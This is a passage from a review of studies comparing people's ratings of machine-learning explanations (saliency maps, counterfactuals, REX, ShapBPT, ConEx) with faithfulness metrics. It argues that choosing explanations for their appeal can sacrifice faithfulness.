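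Developers who choose explanations by rating may choose less faithful ones. In the small model from the first section, let x1 be the snow, and x2 and x3 the dog's ears and muzzle. The Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5), so a faithful map highlights the snow most. A person who recognises huskies by their faces would probably prefer a map that ranks the snow last, but a map like that did worse on both deletion and insertion in that section.

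An older study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021), measured how closely ratings of explanations follow people's own idea of the evidence. It asked ten people per image to outline the areas that best represented the object, and combined the outlines into a graded mask. For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, it compared Grad-CAM maps with these masks and with plain outlines of the whole animal. Another 200 people rated how well the AI was explaining the object on a scale from 1 to 10.

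The ratings correlated more strongly with closeness to the graded masks (0.43) than with closeness to the plain outlines (0.27), so people gave higher ratings to maps that highlighted the parts they considered important, such as faces. A correlation of 0.43 still leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

Mohseni and colleagues also found that raters were more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that highlighted background. This finding is tentative because missed parts produced larger errors, which could alone explain the steeper slope they report. If it holds, raters might mark a map down only slightly for highlighting the snow along with the husky, but they would mark it down heavily for highlighting only the snow, because it would miss the whole dog.

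The paper assumes that the maps are faithful to the classifier, and makes clear that the masks don't measure this. If so, a poor match between a map and its mask suggests that the classifier relies on the wrong thing. Without that assumption, a low rating could mean either that the explanation is bad or that it accurately reflects a bad classifier.

None of these rating studies used a classifier with a known shortcut, so they don't show directly that people give lower ratings to maps that correctly highlight the background. The husky classifier in the 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues would make a good test, because it relied on the background, and Grad-CAM maps helped people predict its output. Researchers could ask new participants to rate those maps alongside false ones that highlight the dog. If the false maps got higher ratings, choosing explanations by rating would discard the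 maps that had helped people predict the classifier.

### Ratings compared with standard metrics

Kazmierczak and colleagues calculated several standard metrics for the saliency maps they had asked people to rate. Rank correlations between four versions of a faithfulness score and the ratings on the first question ranged from −0.05 to 0.08. Each version combines two tests, one that alters the pixels a map marks as important and one that alters the rest.

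This is weak evidence that people are indifferent to faithfulness, because faithfulness scores barely differed between methods. In the one version with published averages, every method scored between 0.11 and 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.02 on the two other main networks. Scores varied much more between images. Though the differences in faithfulness between methods were small, LIME had the highest faithfulness score on ResNet-50 and the lowest rating (2.51), while FullGrad, a gradient method that also uses the network's inner layers, had one of the lowest faithfulness scores and the highest rating (3.50).

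Two other metrics did better. Maps that changed more when the researchers added noise to the image got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.33. Sparser maps also got slightly lower ratings (−0.13). The paper concludes that no metric correlates significantly with the ratings, but the p-values it reports for these two are very small, so the correlations are weak but statistically significant. The −0.33 correlation comes from a simple formula and is not much weaker than the trained model's 0.50.

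Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the predicted ratings to choose an explanation for each image, picking the map with the highest prediction. FullGrad produced nearly half of the chosen maps. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all maps, and the paper concludes that developers can make maps more appealing without making them less faithful. But the faithfulness score differs so little between methods that it could easily miss a loss of faithfulness.

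A second trial shows the danger more clearly. RISE normally weights each random mask by the class score that the classifier gives to the masked image. The researchers replaced part of this weight with the predicted rating:

weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × class score

At λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE. At λ = 1 the classifier's response to the masks no longer matters, and the map shows only what the trained model predicts people will rate highly. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that such maps began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and to leave out others. They warn that the maps may not be useful, since they don't take the classifier's true behaviour into account.

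### A system that withholds poor explanations

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, use people's judgements to determine when an AI should leave a decision to a person. Their system, REX, estimates the quality of an explanation from its attribution scores and from computed measures of faithfulness and stability. If the estimate falls below a threshold, REX withholds both the prediction and the explanation.

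The test of REX on real judgements used five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. The model being explained estimates the chance that a football shot will lead to a goal, based on the positions of the players and the ball. The 175 participants, recruited for their knowledge of the sport, saw a diagram of the shot, the predicted chance and the SHAP score of each feature. They rated how far they agreed with the prediction and, separately, with the explanation. They could also flag features they thought the model had misused.

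After removing careless participants and explanations on which the raters disagreed, the researchers counted explanations with an average rating below 3 as low quality. They then tested how well REX separated these from the rest. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that REX scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen low-quality one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| System | AUROC on people's ratings |
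|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Scorer adapted from PASTA | 0.53 |
| Unusual explanation | 0.49 |
| Uncertain prediction | 0.46 |
| Unusual input | 0.39 |

REX did significantly better than the others, but it still put the poor explanation first in more than a third of such pairs. The comparison is also a little unfair to PASTA, because Stradiotti and colleagues had to remove its image encoder to use it on a table of numbers.

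On five other datasets with simulated judgements, REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99. These scores are weaker evidence of how well it predicts people's ratings, because an explanation counted as good only if it passed tests of faithfulness, stability and plausibility, and REX received the faithfulness and stability values as inputs.

The simulated plausibility test also shows that a system like this might hide discrimination. For three of the datasets, the researchers listed features that a model shouldn't use because they are unfair or possibly spurious, and an explanation could fail the test if it gave them high scores. A faithful explanation that exposes discrimination could therefore count as low quality. Withholding the prediction it explains may well protect the person concerned. But an auditor who sees only the explanations that REX lets through would see the model too favourably, so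 REX should keep the withheld ones for inspection.

### Combining metrics to predict ratings

If no single metric predicts ratings well, several together might. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would change the output, such as a different odour that would make the model classify a poisonous mushroom as edible. They are a different type of explanation from feature attributions, so the results don't carry over directly to saliency maps.

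The study covered 85 explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated twelve explanations on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score and compared it with seven metrics, including the number of changed features and the size of the change.

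Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.31). It measures whether the altered case lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of other classes. Within individual datasets, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64), others correlated positively for obesity, and none correlated significantly for heart disease.

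Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because 1 meant "definitely yes" on their scale and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing the ratings before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse them, a negative correlation means that people were more satisfied with more changes. The datasets disagree in either case.

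They then tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model. On explanations held back from training, most predictions were worse than always guessing the average rating. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination accounted for 33 per cent of the variation, but picking the best of 127 overstates how well it would do on new cases. Accuracy peaked at three or four metrics and then declined as they added more.

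The small amount of data may be as much to blame for the failure as the metrics. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and their average quality scores were close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. A model with seven inputs can't learn much from so few cases. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that they could reliably detect only large effects. The study makes it unlikely that any of these metrics could replace people's ratings, but a combination might help modestly with more data. The fraud analysts' study gives little reason to expect this, since none of its metrics was positively associated with ratings of clarity.

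### Preference studies in papers on new methods

Developers of new methods often ask a few people directly instead of predicting their ratings. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) did so in *ShapBPT*, which introduces a way to approximate Shapley values for regions of an image. The method first merges neighbouring areas of similar colour into larger and larger regions, so its highlights tend to follow the edges of objects.

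Twenty people each looked at four images and ranked four maps of each by how helpful they were for understanding the model's prediction.

| Map | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Shapley values on a rectangular grid | 6% | 3.24 |

People clearly preferred ShapBPT, and it also did well on deletion and insertion. Rashid and colleagues conclude that it gives explanations that "humans actually find most useful". But they measured only perceived usefulness and didn't ask people to predict what the model would do. A map that follows an object's outline looks tidy and sensible whether or not the model relies on the whole object, so we can't tell from the rankings how much of the preference came from the tidy outlines.

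In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) gave 58 people a task with right and wrong answers. Their method divides a saliency map into concepts that people can name, such as "yellow beak". Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example pictures, all for the same class, matched it. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two older concept methods. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

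This result measures people's performance at recognising a concept, not their understanding of how the classifier uses it. ConEx makes recognition easier by starting with concepts that have familiar names. A language model proposes them, and a separate image model finds them in the pictures. ConEx then uses the classifier's responses to determine how much each concept counts.

ConEx also filters the concepts by how well they cover the object. The paper presents this grounding in human concepts as a way to keep explanations from reflecting "incidental background artifacts or dataset biases". That would make the explanations easier to recognise and probably more popular. But if a classifier relies on the background, such as the snow around huskies, a faithful explanation has to include it.
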